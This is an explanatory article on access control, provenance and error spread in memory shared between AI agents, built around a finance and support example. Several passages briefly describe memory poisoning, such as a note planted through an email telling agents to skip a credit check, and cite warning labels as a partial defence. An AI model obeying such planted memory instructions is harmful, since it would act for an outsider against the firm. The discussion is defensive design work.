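# Access control and provenance for memory shared between AI agents

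## What agent memory is and how it differs from document retrieval

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as querying a database or sending an email, and then reacts to the results. The model alone keeps nothing between jobs. Its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change while it works, and its context, all the text it receives for one call, is gone when the call ends. Agent memory is information an agent saves from its own activity and can load in later sessions, such as a customer's preference or a note on which command broke the software last week. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count an agent as "always-on" if it keeps an identity across sessions, owns lasting state that it can change, and uses that state in later actions. An agent that wakes once a day can meet this definition, but one that runs continuously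 does not if it wipes its state after every request.

Many early memory systems assumed one assistant talking to one user. Some newer ones use a shared store, a memory that more than one agent or user can read or write. GitHub (2026) explains that in its programming assistant Copilot, what the coding agent learns about a software project can help the agent that reviews code. Sharing saves work, but it also lets people and programs read an agent's notes that they had no part in writing.

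Suppose a firm's finance agent and support agent share a memory store. Ada works in finance and Ben in support, and only finance staff may open the billing database. Ada asks the finance agent for a cash forecast. The agent looks up a customer, Vale, in the billing database and then saves the sentence "Vale pays 60 days late" as a memory item, which is one stored unit of agent memory. A week later, Ben asks the support agent how to handle a complaint from Vale, and the agent's search returns that sentence. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same case as its example of unauthorized leakage, with a support agent retrieving billing notes meant for finance agents.

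### The life of a memory item

The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) describes the memory cycle with three operators. $M_t$ is the contents of the memory at time $t$, and $\phi_t$ is the material the agent has just produced, such as a tool's output or its own reasoning. Formation, $F(M_t, \phi_t)$, turns that material into candidates for storage. Evolution, $E$, fits the candidates into the existing memory by merging duplicates, settling conflicts or discarding what looks useless. Retrieval, $R(M_t, o_t, Q)$, selects the items relevant to the agent's present observation $o_t$ and its task $Q$.

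In Vale's case the material is a database result. Suppose it showed two invoices, each paid about 60 days late, one of them during a dispute over a damaged delivery. A model read those rows and wrote five words that described the late payments as a habit and left out the dispute. Nobody attacked the system, and the model did nothing unusual, since memory formation is meant to select what to keep.

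The loss from that selection can be measured. In *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 12 memory systems and then varied single parts of some of them. In one system, LightMem, they stored either users' words verbatim, a model-written summary of each session, or a compressed version that cut filler but kept the original phrasing. On LoCoMo, a test of questions about long conversations, verbatim storage scored 24.2 out of 100 for exactly matching answers, compared with 23.6 for compression and 8.5 for summaries. On a second test, LongMemEval, verbatim storage scored 26.0 and compression 10.7. These tests reward exact names and dates, so they probably overstate the loss for an agent that needs only the gist, but payment records require exact dates.

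The system next stores the sentence with an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The text can be stored separately from the search index. *Raven* (2026) describes a framework for combining agents, which keeps memories as plain text files that survive independently of the index. When Ben's question arrives, the system computes an embedding for it, finds the stored items with the nearest embeddings, and places their text in the support agent's context. The sentence about Vale then appears beside Ben's question as ordinary text. Unless the system adds a label, nothing in the context indicates that the sentence came from two invoices, or from billing at all.

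Then Vale starts paying on time, and the stored fact is out of date. Systems handle this differently. Zep, which stores facts as a graph of linked entities, marks the old fact as no longer valid and keeps it with its dates. Mem0 lets a model issue update and delete commands. Others add the new fact and keep the old one, or delete the least-used memories when space runs short. On LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed, Zhou and colleagues scored Zep at 44.4, Mem0 at 15.6 and an ordinary search over stored text at 20.0, so a purpose-built memory system can handle outdated facts worse than ordinary search does.

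In principle, the cycle ends with deletion. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works, of which 269 deal with retrieval, 66 with forgetting and 27 with rollback, which means undoing decisions that a bad record caused. They deliberately searched for work on governance and rollback, so the imbalance in the field at large may be greater.

### Facts, summaries, traces, lessons and skills

The sentence about Vale is a saved fact, but the same session could have produced other kinds of memory. A full trace would hold every message, query and result, including details the agent saw only in passing. A summary would compress the session into a paragraph. A lesson would be guidance for later agents, such as checking for open disputes before calling a customer a late payer. A skill file would contain a procedure for building the forecast, perhaps with code.

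These forms differ in how quickly they go out of date and how easily other agents can reuse them. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) describes an agent that operates a scanning tunneling microscope, which images surfaces atom by atom. The agent's memory includes a sequence of motor movements that is safe on one sample and dangerous on another. Its skills hold general techniques, such as how to condition the microscope's tip. A second agent could use the tip technique with little context, but the motor sequence is hazardous unless the name of the sample comes with it.

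In *OpenKAGE* (2026), a group of agents explores an open world and exchanges textual knowledge differently from skills. The agents share textual knowledge as statements reworded so that they do not depend on which agent made them. They share skills as unchanged code, and only the agent that wrote a skill may revise or retire it. Errors also have different consequences, because agents execute a wrong skill as code, whereas a model may still weigh a wrong fact against other evidence.

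Storage rules can also depend on the form of the memory. *Memory-Skill Isomorphism* (2026) proposes keeping raw history in an append-only log, while the agent rewrites its current knowledge after a check. Both experience and procedures use the layout of a skill file, which loads in stages: a short description is always in the context, the body opens when a task matches, and supporting material stays on disk until the agent needs it. The short description alone can disclose what is in the file. If it reads "how to handle Vale's late payments", Ben can learn most of the file's contents from that line.

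### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching passages from a document collection and placing them in a model's context before it answers. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who joined a text-generating model to a search index of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. For a question $x$, the system finds the best-matching passages $z$ and weighs the answers $y$ that each one supports:

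$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor is the retriever's estimate that a passage is relevant, and the second is the generator's probability of the answer given the question and that passage. Part of the appeal was that people could update the system without retraining it. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 offices of world leaders that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and built one index from each date. With the matching index, the system named about 70% of the leaders correctly. It named 12% correctly with the 2018 index and the 2016 leaders, and 4% with the 2016 index and the 2018 leaders. They called the index a "non-parametric memory". The word "memory" has since caused some confusion, because the system never wrote anything to the index.

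Zhou and colleagues describe retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as typically stateless and read-only, in contrast to a store that an agent keeps updating. This is the main difference between document retrieval and agent memory, and the others follow from it.

| | RAG over documents | Agent memory |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes | People or business systems | The agent, often with no human review |
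| When | Before the question, on the publisher's schedule | During the agent's work or just after it |
| Rewriting by a model | Usually none: the index holds passages of the original | Common: a model extracts, summarizes or merges |
| Permissions | The indexer can copy them from the source file | Often no single source to copy from |
| Effect of a mistaken answer | The collection stays as it was | The agent may save the mistake and build on it |
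| Deletion | Remove the document and its index entries | Remove the item and whatever models made from it |

The row on permissions matters most for sharing. If the firm indexes its file server, each passage comes from one file, and the indexer can attach that file's list of permitted readers to the passage. Ben's search then skips passages from files he can't open. The sentence about Vale came from a query that the finance agent ran for Ada, perhaps mixed with a remark she made in the chat, so it has no source file with a list to attach. The billing database has permissions, but they apply to its tables and rows, not to sentences derived from them.

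A memory can sometimes use the access list of its source system. GitHub (2026) announced in May that when a Copilot agent asks permission to save a memory, the prompt now shows whether the entry will be a personal preference, visible only to that user, or a fact about the repository, visible to everyone who contributes to it. Repository facts can therefore use the contributor list that already exists for the code. This works because each such fact concerns one repository, whereas a fact about a customer may draw on billing, support tickets and email, which have different readers.

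Errors can also last longer in agent memory than in document retrieval. *SoK* (2026), a review of retrieval systems that agents control, describes traditional RAG as rebuilding its picture of the world with every query. A misread passage therefore affects only one answer, because the passage itself is unchanged for the next query. But when an agent saves its misreading to memory, it changes the evidence that later queries draw on. Suppose the support agent reads that Vale pays late and records that Vale is a credit risk. A third agent then finds both entries, which seem to confirm each other even though they rest on the same two invoices.

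Documents can be wrong too, so RAG is not a safe baseline. Ding and colleagues cite a study by Yadav in which standard RAG returned outdated facts 15 to 40% of the time when the underlying knowledge was changing. But a document collection usually has an original that someone maintains. Copilot's designers gave its memory something similar. Entries cite locations in the code, and agents check those locations before relying on an entry (GitHub, 2026). Entries also expire after 28 days.

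Deleting a document from an index is a defined operation, even if copies remain in old answers. With agent memory, an administrator may not be able to delete even the original item. GitHub notes that when an administrator turns off Copilot's memory for a repository, the system stops storing and reading repository facts, but the existing ones remain. Summaries and lessons derived from an item are even harder to find.

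### Why the search looks the same

None of this shows in the search step. The retriever of Lewis and colleagues scores a passage by

$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\big(d(z) \cdot q(x)\big)$$

where $d(z)$ is the embedding of the passage and $q(x)$ the embedding of the question. Memory systems such as Mem0 rank their items by the same kind of comparison. The formula has two inputs, the text and the question. It has no term for who wrote the text, who is asking, what the text was derived from or whether it still holds. A paragraph from the firm's handbook and the sentence about Vale can come out of one index with equal scores and enter the context looking alike.

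A developer can point a working RAG system at an agent's notes and get relevant results, but testing for relevance will not reveal which inputs the retrieval is missing. Margalit and colleagues write retrieval as a function of the question, the agent asking, the governing rules and the conditions on time. Similarity to the question can still be used to find candidates, but the other three inputs have to determine which of them the agent receives.

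Researchers also have trouble separating agent memory from document retrieval. Hu and colleagues observe that both fields use vector indexes, knowledge graphs and semantic search, and that each has claimed the HippoRAG system as its own. Agentic RAG, in which the model decides when and what to search, comes closest to agent memory. Hu and colleagues distinguish the two because agentic RAG usually searches an external database, while agent memory builds up from the agent's own tasks.

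### Cases that test the distinction

A search index over old chats looks like plain RAG. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first well-known examples. It treats the model's context like a computer's working memory and outside storage like its disk, and gives the model functions for moving text between the two. The system saves every message word for word in a searchable archive. On questions about details from five earlier conversations, GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly with only a summary of those conversations and 92.5% with MemGPT's search over the full history.

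No model rewrites the chat archive, so errors accumulate in it slowly, much as they do in a document collection. For permissions, it still counts as agent memory, because a chat has no access list from a file server, only the participants who were present. Its weakness is that the agent has to think to search it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, uses the term "memory blindness" for an agent that doesn't know the critical fact is in storage.

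A wiki is a document collection while agents only read it, but once they write to it, some of its pages are agent memory. Those pages have named authors, a revision history and page permissions, which many dedicated memory systems lack. However, the page permissions may be wrong for the text an agent adds. If the finance agent writes the sentence about Vale on a page open to the whole company, the wiki will apply that page's permissions correctly and Ben will read billing data. The text should keep the permissions of its source instead of taking on those of the page.

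The summary an agent writes when its context fills up is harder to classify. In MemGPT, the system warns the model when the context is, for example, 70% full. At the limit, it removes perhaps half of the messages and writes a new summary from the old one and the removed messages. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of memory that includes images and sound, separates managing a context from keeping a memory, and within one session the summary is part of managing the context. Hu and colleagues think the boundary effectively dissolves here. For access control, we can still draw one. The summary becomes memory when a later session or another agent starts from it, because it then has different readers, even though the text is the same. By then, a single sentence may mix billing details with harmless ones, and nobody can extract the part Ben is allowed to see without rewriting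 it.

Knowledge trained into weights falls outside the definition because it contains no separate items to load, label or remove, though Hu and colleagues include it in their survey as "parametric memory". Ding and colleagues point out that you can't delete a fact from a weight matrix as you would delete a row from a table. Some systems confine what they learn to small add-on sets of weights, which limits the damage from a bad update, but the add-on still mixes many facts. Anyone allowed to query the trained model might be able to extract anything in it, so the firm would have to control access to the model or the add-on as a whole.

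### Roles, attributes and four meanings of "safe"

Authorization is the decision whether a principal, meaning a person, agent or service whose identity a system recognizes, may perform an operation. Two established methods predate AI agents. Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles and assigns people to them. If finance staff may read payment records, Ada can read them because she has the finance role, but Ben, who does not have it, cannot. Attribute-based access control applies a rule to facts about the requester, the item and the situation. Such a rule might let Ben read Vale's payment record only while he is handling an open billing dispute with Vale. *GATEMEM* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that many people share, includes a medical case that shows why roles alone can fall short. A family member may learn the time of a patient's appointment but not the laboratory results,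 so the decision depends on which patient the requester is related to. Both methods work only if stored items carry the information that the rules test. For example, a rule that reserves billing data for finance staff cannot protect a stored sentence that is not marked as coming from billing.

Keeping the sentence from Ben protects only confidentiality, which means that an item reaches only those entitled to it. Memory should also be useful and correct. If the finance agent refuses Vale credit because of one disputed delivery, the firm has made a bad decision even though no confidential information leaked. Memory should resist manipulation, so that a stranger can't use an email to plant a note instructing agents to skip Vale's credit check. Finally, it should be lawful and reversible. If Vale is a person rather than a company, a note about Vale is personal data, and the firm needs grounds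 for holding it and a way to withdraw it along with anything agents derived from it.

These four can come apart, and the scoring in *GATEMEM* reflects this for most of them. The benchmark measures the share $U$ of legitimate requests that an assistant answers properly, the share $A$ of access tests that it fails and the share $F$ of deletion tests that it fails, and multiplies them:

$$\text{score} = U \cdot (1 - A) \cdot (1 - F)$$

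An assistant that answers 90% of legitimate requests but fails half the access tests and a fifth of the deletion tests scores 0.36, and one that refuses everyone scores zero. No method the benchmark's designers tried did well on all three measures. The deletion test covers only what the assistant can later reveal, so an assistant can pass while a copy remains in a database. The score also doesn't account for planted content. The three aims conflict in ordinary design choices. Storing Ada's whole session verbatim would let later agents answer more questions correctly than a five-word note does, but it would also give the support agent more to leak and the firm more to erase.

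## What one agent gains from another's memories, and the errors it inherits

A shared store exposes a firm to leaks and leaves it with more data to erase. Its most obvious benefit is that a second agent can skip work the first has already done. Argha, who works at the software company Arcade.dev, describes a coding agent that explored an unfamiliar project for 30 turns, at a model cost of $1.31, before it could answer a question about the code. It then wrote notes on the project's architecture and conventions to a shared store. A second agent read those notes and answered in 5 turns for $0.16. The saving varies between models, and enough later agents must use the notes to recover the cost of writing them.

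Both of those agents worked on the same project. If memories also help with different work, a firm has a reason to pool them widely. Researchers have tested for this benefit mostly with programming tasks and questions about images.

### Lessons that carry over to other tasks

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, gave a coding agent memories from kinds of programming other than the one it was doing. They used six benchmarks, including short competition problems (LiveCodeBench), bug fixes in real software projects (SWE-Bench Verified), command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2) and machine-learning research (MLGym-Bench). The agent, running on the small model GPT-5-mini, first attempted every task. The history of each attempt recorded the task and the agent's reasoning, action and result at every step. A model judged whether the attempt had succeeded, and the researchers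 turned the history into memories in four formats. For each new task, the system searched the memories from the other five benchmarks and added the three closest matches to the agent's prompt. The scores below are the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in three tries.

| Memory format | What it keeps | Average of all six | Terminal-Bench 2 | MLGym-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing | 0.523 | 0.315 | 0.667 |
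| Trajectory | Every action and result, without the reasoning | 0.534 | 0.270 | 0.583 |
| Workflow | A goal and the actions worth reusing | 0.538 | 0.348 | 0.583 |
| Summary | The task, what happened, and why it worked or failed | 0.546 | 0.371 | 0.667 |
| Insight | A general lesson that names no specific files | 0.560 | 0.360 | 0.750 |

Insights raised the average by 3.7 points. Some differences on single benchmarks are tiny in absolute terms. MLGym-Bench scores move in steps of one twelfth, so the rise from 0.667 to 0.750 is probably one extra task. Trajectories lowered scores on two benchmarks but raised the SWE-Bench Verified score from 0.730 to 0.770, the same gain as insights. Insights also improved two larger models, DeepSeek V3.2 by 2.6 points and Qwen3-Coder by 1.8.

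Individual runs show why the general lessons did better. In one, the agent copied commands from a stored trajectory and hit errors, because the commands suited the earlier task and its software. In another, the agent failed to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, when it had no memory to draw on. It succeeded with an insight from a LiveCodeBench problem, which advised writing a few quick tests inside a script to check a fix and contained nothing about Django. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 sort all the cases in which insights turned failure into success, and reusable algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of them. Most of the benefit came from working habits, such as reading the code before editing it, making small changes and checking the required output format.

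The agent's average score on three of the benchmarks also rose steadily as the researchers enlarged the memory pool from a quarter of its full size, but the kind of memory mattered more than the number. With 431 insights, the agent averaged 0.630 on those benchmarks, up from 0.584 with no memory. Agent KB, an earlier system that drew on 5,899 memories from general reasoning tasks, averaged 0.613.

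To separate generality from format, Kim and colleagues asked a model to guess the original task from each insight alone. The 30% of insights that revealed least about their origin led to an average of 0.534, compared with 0.523 for the 30% that revealed most. The gap is small, but it suggests that usefulness and confidentiality need not conflict for this kind of memory.

Any agent in the firm could use the lesson "Check for open disputes before calling a customer a late payer." But the fact "Vale pays 60 days late" is useless without the name and the number, which are also the confidential parts. These experiments therefore provide much stronger support for sharing lessons about how to work than for sharing facts about customers.

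### Whose memories help whom

Agents that share a store often run on different models, so Kim and colleagues also swapped memories between models. This time they measured the share of single attempts that succeeded, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Model solving the tasks | No memory | Another model's memories | Its own memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.515 | 0.518 (from DeepSeek V3.2), 0.528 (from Qwen3-Coder) | 0.543 |
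| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 | 0.501 (from GPT-5-mini) | 0.511 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.402 | 0.413 (from GPT-5-mini) | 0.413 |

Every average with memory is better than the one without, and Kim and colleagues conclude that memories transfer between models but that an agent's own work best. They suspect that memories carry the biases of the model that wrote them. In the table, two of the models did best with their own memories, while Qwen3-Coder did equally well with GPT-5-mini's. The gain from DeepSeek's memories is small and may be noise, since GPT-5-mini did slightly worse with them than with no memory on two of the three benchmarks.

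An earlier experiment with images found that a weak model could do better with other models' memories than with its own. In *ViLoMem* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), whenever a model answered a question about a picture wrongly, the system compared the model's reasoning with the correct answer and stored a guideline on what the model had misread or misreasoned. The researchers then replaced each model's memories with those from two other models. The smallest model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 71.3% with the borrowed memories and 69.9% with its own on MMMU, a set of college-level questions. On MathVista, which tests mathematics with diagrams, it scored 79.2% with the borrowed memories and 77.9% with its own. Qwen3-VL-235B, which is roughly thirty times larger, did slightly worse with borrowed memories on both tests.

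Bo and colleagues attribute the small model's gain to the better memories of stronger models, but their setup allows other explanations. Large Qwen models appear to have written all the guidelines, so the small model's "own" memories were probably a larger model's notes on the small model's mistakes. The borrowed set also drew on the mistakes of two models instead of one. Because it came from the same benchmark, it may have covered questions the small model had yet to answer.

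*EpiCon* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) varied the harness as well as the model. A harness is the program that runs a model as an agent by giving it tools and managing its steps. OpenAI's harness Codex, running the model Qwen3.8-27B, built a bank of lessons from 1,000 practice questions. The researchers then froze the bank and gave it to other agents. Codex running a different model, Gemma4-31B, scored 3.2 points higher with the bank than without memory, averaged over eleven benchmarks of visual tasks. A harness from DeepSeek, running Qwen3.8-27B, gained 4.2 points.

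The published scores also allow a comparison between borrowed memory banks and those the borrowers built themselves. Codex with Gemma averages 47.2 with the borrowed bank and 48.2 with its own. The DeepSeek harness averages 54.6 with the borrowed bank and 53.4 with its own. Nearly all of that 1.2-point difference comes from ParseBench, a document-reading test on which Codex outperformed the DeepSeek harness before either had any memory.

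The same pattern appeared when the two harnesses extended each other's banks. On ParseBench, the DeepSeek harness rose from 52.3 to 65.9 after Codex added lessons to its bank, while Codex fell from 63.4 to 58.9 after the DeepSeek harness added lessons to Codex's bank. On MATH-Vision, where the DeepSeek harness was stronger, it lost 3.2 points after Codex's additions, and Codex gained almost nothing from the DeepSeek harness's lessons. The contributor's skill at the particular task therefore seems to matter more than its general ability. Both harnesses still improved on average, by 2.1 and 3.2 points, but part of the gain may be due to the extended banks drawing on twice as many practice questions.

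An agent cannot always know in advance whether a contributor is better than it is. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *XferAgent*, handle this by letting an agent start from others' results and gradually replace them with its own. Their system scores a memory by

$$s = \frac{z + \kappa \, s_{\text{others}}}{n + \kappa}$$

where $s_{\text{others}}$ is how well other agents did on tasks for which they had this memory, $n$ is the number of times the present agent has used it, $z$ is the sum of the agent's own results on those occasions, and $\kappa$ sets how much weight others' results receive. Suppose other agents succeeded 80% of the time and $\kappa$ is 4. The memory starts with a score of 0.8. If the agent then fails four times with it, the score drops to 0.4, and after twelve failures to 0.2.

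Li and colleagues tested the memory system XferAgent on GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tool use. The model GPT-5.6 Luna answered 48.2% correctly without memory and 52.2% with XferAgent, a gain of 12 questions out of 301. With each of five rival memory systems, the model did worse than with no memory, scoring between 41.9% and 47.5%. XferAgent scored 46.8% when it could use only the agent's own experience and 50.8% when it could use only shared experience. Li and colleagues write that the agent's own experience contributed more, but these figures suggest that shared experience did.

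The result may be partly due to chance. In a separate check on 45 questions, Li and colleagues changed two settings that turned out to have no effect on which memories the agent received, and accuracy still fell by up to 11 points. A wrong memory can also keep a high score if it often appears beside good ones, because the scoring rule credits every memory in the prompt with the result of the whole task.

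### When a memory makes an agent worse

Experience from one task can lower performance on another, which researchers call negative transfer. Kim and colleagues examined the tasks that their agent solved without memory but failed with it. Some memories resembled the new task only on the surface and led the agent to wrong assumptions. For example, it applied a way of writing files in R to a C++ program. Others led the agent to stop after its own superficial checks, so it missed part of the specification. In a third group of failures, the agent followed a generally sound practice when the task required something else.

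Memories are more likely to hurt an agent's performance when they come from less similar tasks. When Bo and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B only memories from benchmarks other than the one it was taking, it did worse on three of six benchmarks than it did with no memory. The largest drop was from 73.1% to 70.7% on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions. But when they pooled memories from four mathematics benchmarks and tested the model on a fifth, it scored 74.6%, compared with 73.9% using memories from the fifth. This suggests that a large pool of memories from closely related tasks can be as useful as a small pool from the same task.

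Even an agent's own memories can lower its performance. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, Codex with Qwen scored 79.5 without memory on a test of questions about long documents, but 66.1 with a memory bank it had built itself. Its score rose to 80.3 after the DeepSeek harness extended the bank.

Kim and colleagues tested two more elaborate ways of retrieving memories, and both did worse than simply taking the three closest matches, which averaged 0.630. Having a model choose the best three of 20 candidates averaged 0.598, and having it rewrite the memories to fit the task averaged 0.608. They attribute this to the difficulty of foreseeing, at the start of a long task, which advice the agent will need. Firms would do well to compare agents with and without the shared store on their own work, because an average gain across benchmarks can hide a loss on the one task that matters to them.

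### How an honest mistake spreads

Benchmarks mostly measure whether advice helps, but a shared store will also contain factual errors that nobody intended. The sentence about Vale is an example, because it leaves out the dispute. If it stayed in the finance agent's private memory, it would mislead only the people that agent serves, and Ada might catch the error because she knows about the damaged delivery. Once the sentence is shared, agents across the firm use it on behalf of people who have no reason to doubt it.

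*Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) describes the test version of Team Memory that the Chinese technology company Tencent released in August. The product stores facts and preferences from chats, procedures from completed work, pages that it builds from documents, and an index of the team's code. The owner of an item can keep it private, open it to the team, restrict it to certain users, roles or agents, or assign it to a single agent. New items are private by default, and procedures are reviewed before anyone shares them.

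These controls determine who can read an item, but they do nothing about errors in it. Kerner found that Tencent's documentation covered each item's ownership, version and status. It described no way to correct or expire a fact that other agents had already read and reused, or to resolve a conflict between two agents' memories. If Ada shared the sentence about Vale with the whole team, Team Memory would deliver it as configured, even if it was wrong. Austin Green, one of the users Kerner quotes, expected shared memory to become inaccurate faster than a single agent's, because one outdated entry reaches people who never saw the session that produced it.

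Outdated notes can waste a lot of work, even between two sessions of a coding agent. In *Handover*, Pandey describes watching an agent review a copy of a project that was 288 saved changes behind the main version. Nearly every problem it reported was already fixed in the main version. The agent had relied on a handoff note that nobody had checked and that it had no way to check.

Models are also poor at noticing when new evidence overturns an old memory without contradicting it outright. *Agent memory*, a guide from an industry group called the Agentic AI Foundation, cites STALE, a benchmark of 400 such situations. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% of the questions right. Some models recognized that a fact was out of date and then acted on it anyway. In Vale's case, the new evidence might be a payment that arrives on time. An agent would have to infer from the payment that the old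 description no longer holds, then apply that conclusion when it next decides on Vale's credit. Newer models may do better, but there is no guarantee that every agent reading a shared store runs on one.

A memory can also be right about what happened and wrong about who was responsible. Suppose Ada mentions in a chat that Ben would like to stop Vale's credit, and the finance agent records that Ada has decided to stop it. Because the record presents a suggestion from support as a decision by finance, other agents will give it more weight than it deserves, and anyone who wants to question it will go to the wrong person. Checking the invoices would not expose the error, because the facts about Vale's payments are unchanged.

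Repetition can make any of these errors look better supported. XferAgent ranks a shared memory higher when more agents have contributed it, and it merges memories with similar wording. An agent that reads a lesson and records it again in similar words would therefore count as a second contributor, even though it has learned nothing new. The system records which shared memories were in the prompt when an agent produced a new one. A stricter version could use that record to count only agents that reached the lesson independently.

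### Telling an agent that the memory is not its own

In the conference talk *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, Argha proposes a simple precaution. The server delivering a stored note should put a warning in front of it that another agent wrote the note and that it may be out of date. In a controlled test by Arcade.dev, such warnings cut one kind of contamination of the reading agent's context from 88.8% to 33.3%, which is the most widely repeated figure.

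The published description of the talk omits the models, the number of trials and a definition of contamination. The figures might refer to agents that believed outdated facts or to agents that obeyed stray instructions, and a warning could work differently against each. Argha also acknowledges that some kinds of attack remain unsolved. Even if the figures are accurate, a third of cases remain contaminated. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* calls the result a large improvement but "a terrible security boundary". A warning is only more text in the context, and the model may not follow it.

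Argha combines the warning with information the agent can check. Each note ends with a record of who wrote it and when. A note about code also stores an identifier for the version of the file at that time. When another agent reads the note, the system can compare that identifier with the current version's, and a mismatch shows that the file has changed. This would have helped the agent that Pandey watched. But the comparison detects only changes to the file, so a note that was wrong from the start will pass until someone edits the file.

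An agent can check a shared memory against its source only if it can open that source. Ben's support agent has no access to the billing database. If a label warns it that the sentence about Vale may be unreliable, it can ignore the sentence or ask someone in finance, but it can't look up the invoices. It is better to check memories that cross such a boundary before sharing them, while the agent that made them can still see the evidence.

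### Choosing what enters the shared store

Several designs therefore treat sharing as a separate decision from saving. The finance agent can save any notes in its own memory, but an item enters the shared store only after someone or something selects it. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide suggests keeping stable preferences, approved conventions, important decisions and verified facts in lasting memory. It advises against keeping raw tool output, speculation, temporary errors, passwords and text from untrusted sources. It also warns against inferring too much from one event, such as treating a user's choice of Python for one prototype as a permanent preference. By that standard, two late invoices do not establish how Vale usually pays.

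Software can do part of the selection. XferAgent lets each agent keep a detailed version of its own experiences and shares a reduced one, without the original task, the final answer or the full history. Li and colleagues note that this limits what the agent discloses but does not formally guarantee privacy. Zeng and colleagues used a stricter filter when they prepared training examples for the small model that revises memories in EpiCon. They ran the same task with the old memory and with the proposed revision, and kept the revision only if it turned a failure into a success, or if it shortened the text and the task still succeeded.

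Replaying tasks in this way suits lessons about how to work, provided that someone knows the correct answers. It doesn't suit the sentence about Vale, because a forecast that includes the sentence may turn out well or badly for many other reasons, and the firm won't find out for months. Facts like this need to be checked against their source, by a person if a program can't judge whether the wording is fair.

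Human review can easily cost more than sharing saves. In Argha's example, each reuse of the notes saved $1.15. At $60 an hour, a five-minute review costs the firm $5, so the notes must be reused five times before the savings cover it. If agents propose 200 items a day, reviewing them at five minutes each takes nearly 17 hours, the work of two full-time reviewers. Under that load, reviewers tend to start approving items without reading them closely.

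The argument for review is stronger when an error would be expensive. Let $n$ be the number of times agents will use an item, $h$ the cost of each use if it is wrong, $p$ the chance that it is wrong before review, $q$ the chance that it is still in the store and wrong after review, and $r$ the cost of reviewing it. Leaving aside the good items that a reviewer might reject, review pays for itself when

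$$n \, h \, (p - q) > r$$

Suppose one item in ten is wrong, the reviewer catches half of the errors, a wrong item costs $50 each time an agent acts on it, and a review costs $5. Review then saves an average of $2.50 per use, so it is worthwhile for any item that agents will use more than twice. A firm can skip review for a note that only Ada's own agent will read once, but it should review a claim about a customer's credit that all its agents can find. It can keep the workload down by asking for review only when someone wants to share an item with more readers.

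The reviewer also needs the right access. "Vale pays 60 days late" looks plausible, and a person who sees only that sentence will approve it. To notice what is missing, the reviewer has to open the two invoices and find the dispute, which takes longer and requires permission to use the billing database. Ada could do it, but a general administrator of the shared store might not be able to.

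## Whose identity and permissions an agent carries

The billing database checks who Ada is before it shows her the two invoices. The shared store should make a similar check before it returns a memory, but an agent's request involves more parties than a person's. When Ben asks the support agent about Vale, five identities matter.

| Party | In this case | Why its identity matters |
|---|---|---|
| Human served | Ben | He will read the answer, so his permissions should limit it |
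| Agent | The support agent | The firm may trust it with less than it trusts Ben with |
| Operator | The firm, or a vendor running the agent | It configures the agent and holds its keys |
| Memory service | The shared store | It enforces the rules, and agents rely on what it returns |
| Original writer | The finance agent, working for Ada | The sentence came from data that Ada was allowed to read |

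Ada and the finance agent take no part in Ben's request, so the store's only information about them is what it saved with the item. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) also distinguishes an agent's software from each running instance of it. A firm may run ten instances of the support agent, and an attacker might control only one.

### Authentication and delegation

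Authentication means checking that a party is who it claims to be. A person can prove this with a password or a fingerprint, but an agent has no fingerprint. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, points out that an agent's behavior can't identify it either, because the same prompt may lead to different actions. Standards bodies mostly treat agents as workloads, which are running programs that an operator can replace at any moment. Each workload gets a cryptographic credential that ties it to the person or organization it acts for.

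Authenticating the support agent still leaves open whom it is serving. Many agents simply impersonate their users. If the support agent logs in with Ben's password, the store sees only Ben and can't apply a stricter rule to the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for signing in, recommends delegation "on behalf of" the user instead. The agent presents an access token, a signed piece of data, with one field naming Ben and another naming the support agent. The store can then return only the items that both of them may read:

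$$\text{readable} = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{agent}}$$

Here $P_{\text{user}}$ is the set of items the user may read, and $P_{\text{agent}}$ is the set the agent may read. Ben doesn't get the sentence about Vale even if the agent has wide permissions. Ada doesn't get it through the support agent either, unless the firm has cleared that agent for billing data.

Developers often give all their agents one service key, a long secret string that the agents send with every request. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that such keys do not prove identity, since any person or program that obtains one can use it. They also tend to give broad access. With a shared key, a request from the finance agent working for Ada carries the same identity as one from the support agent working for Ben. The store therefore can't apply a rule about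 Ben, and after a leak its log shows only that the key was used to read the sentence. If agents also write with that key, the store has no record of who wrote what.

Adding "user: Ben" to the request doesn't prove that Ben sent it, because whoever holds the key can type any name. The name has to come from a source the caller can't alter. If Ben reaches the agent through a chat service, for example, the identification is only as reliable as that service's account system.

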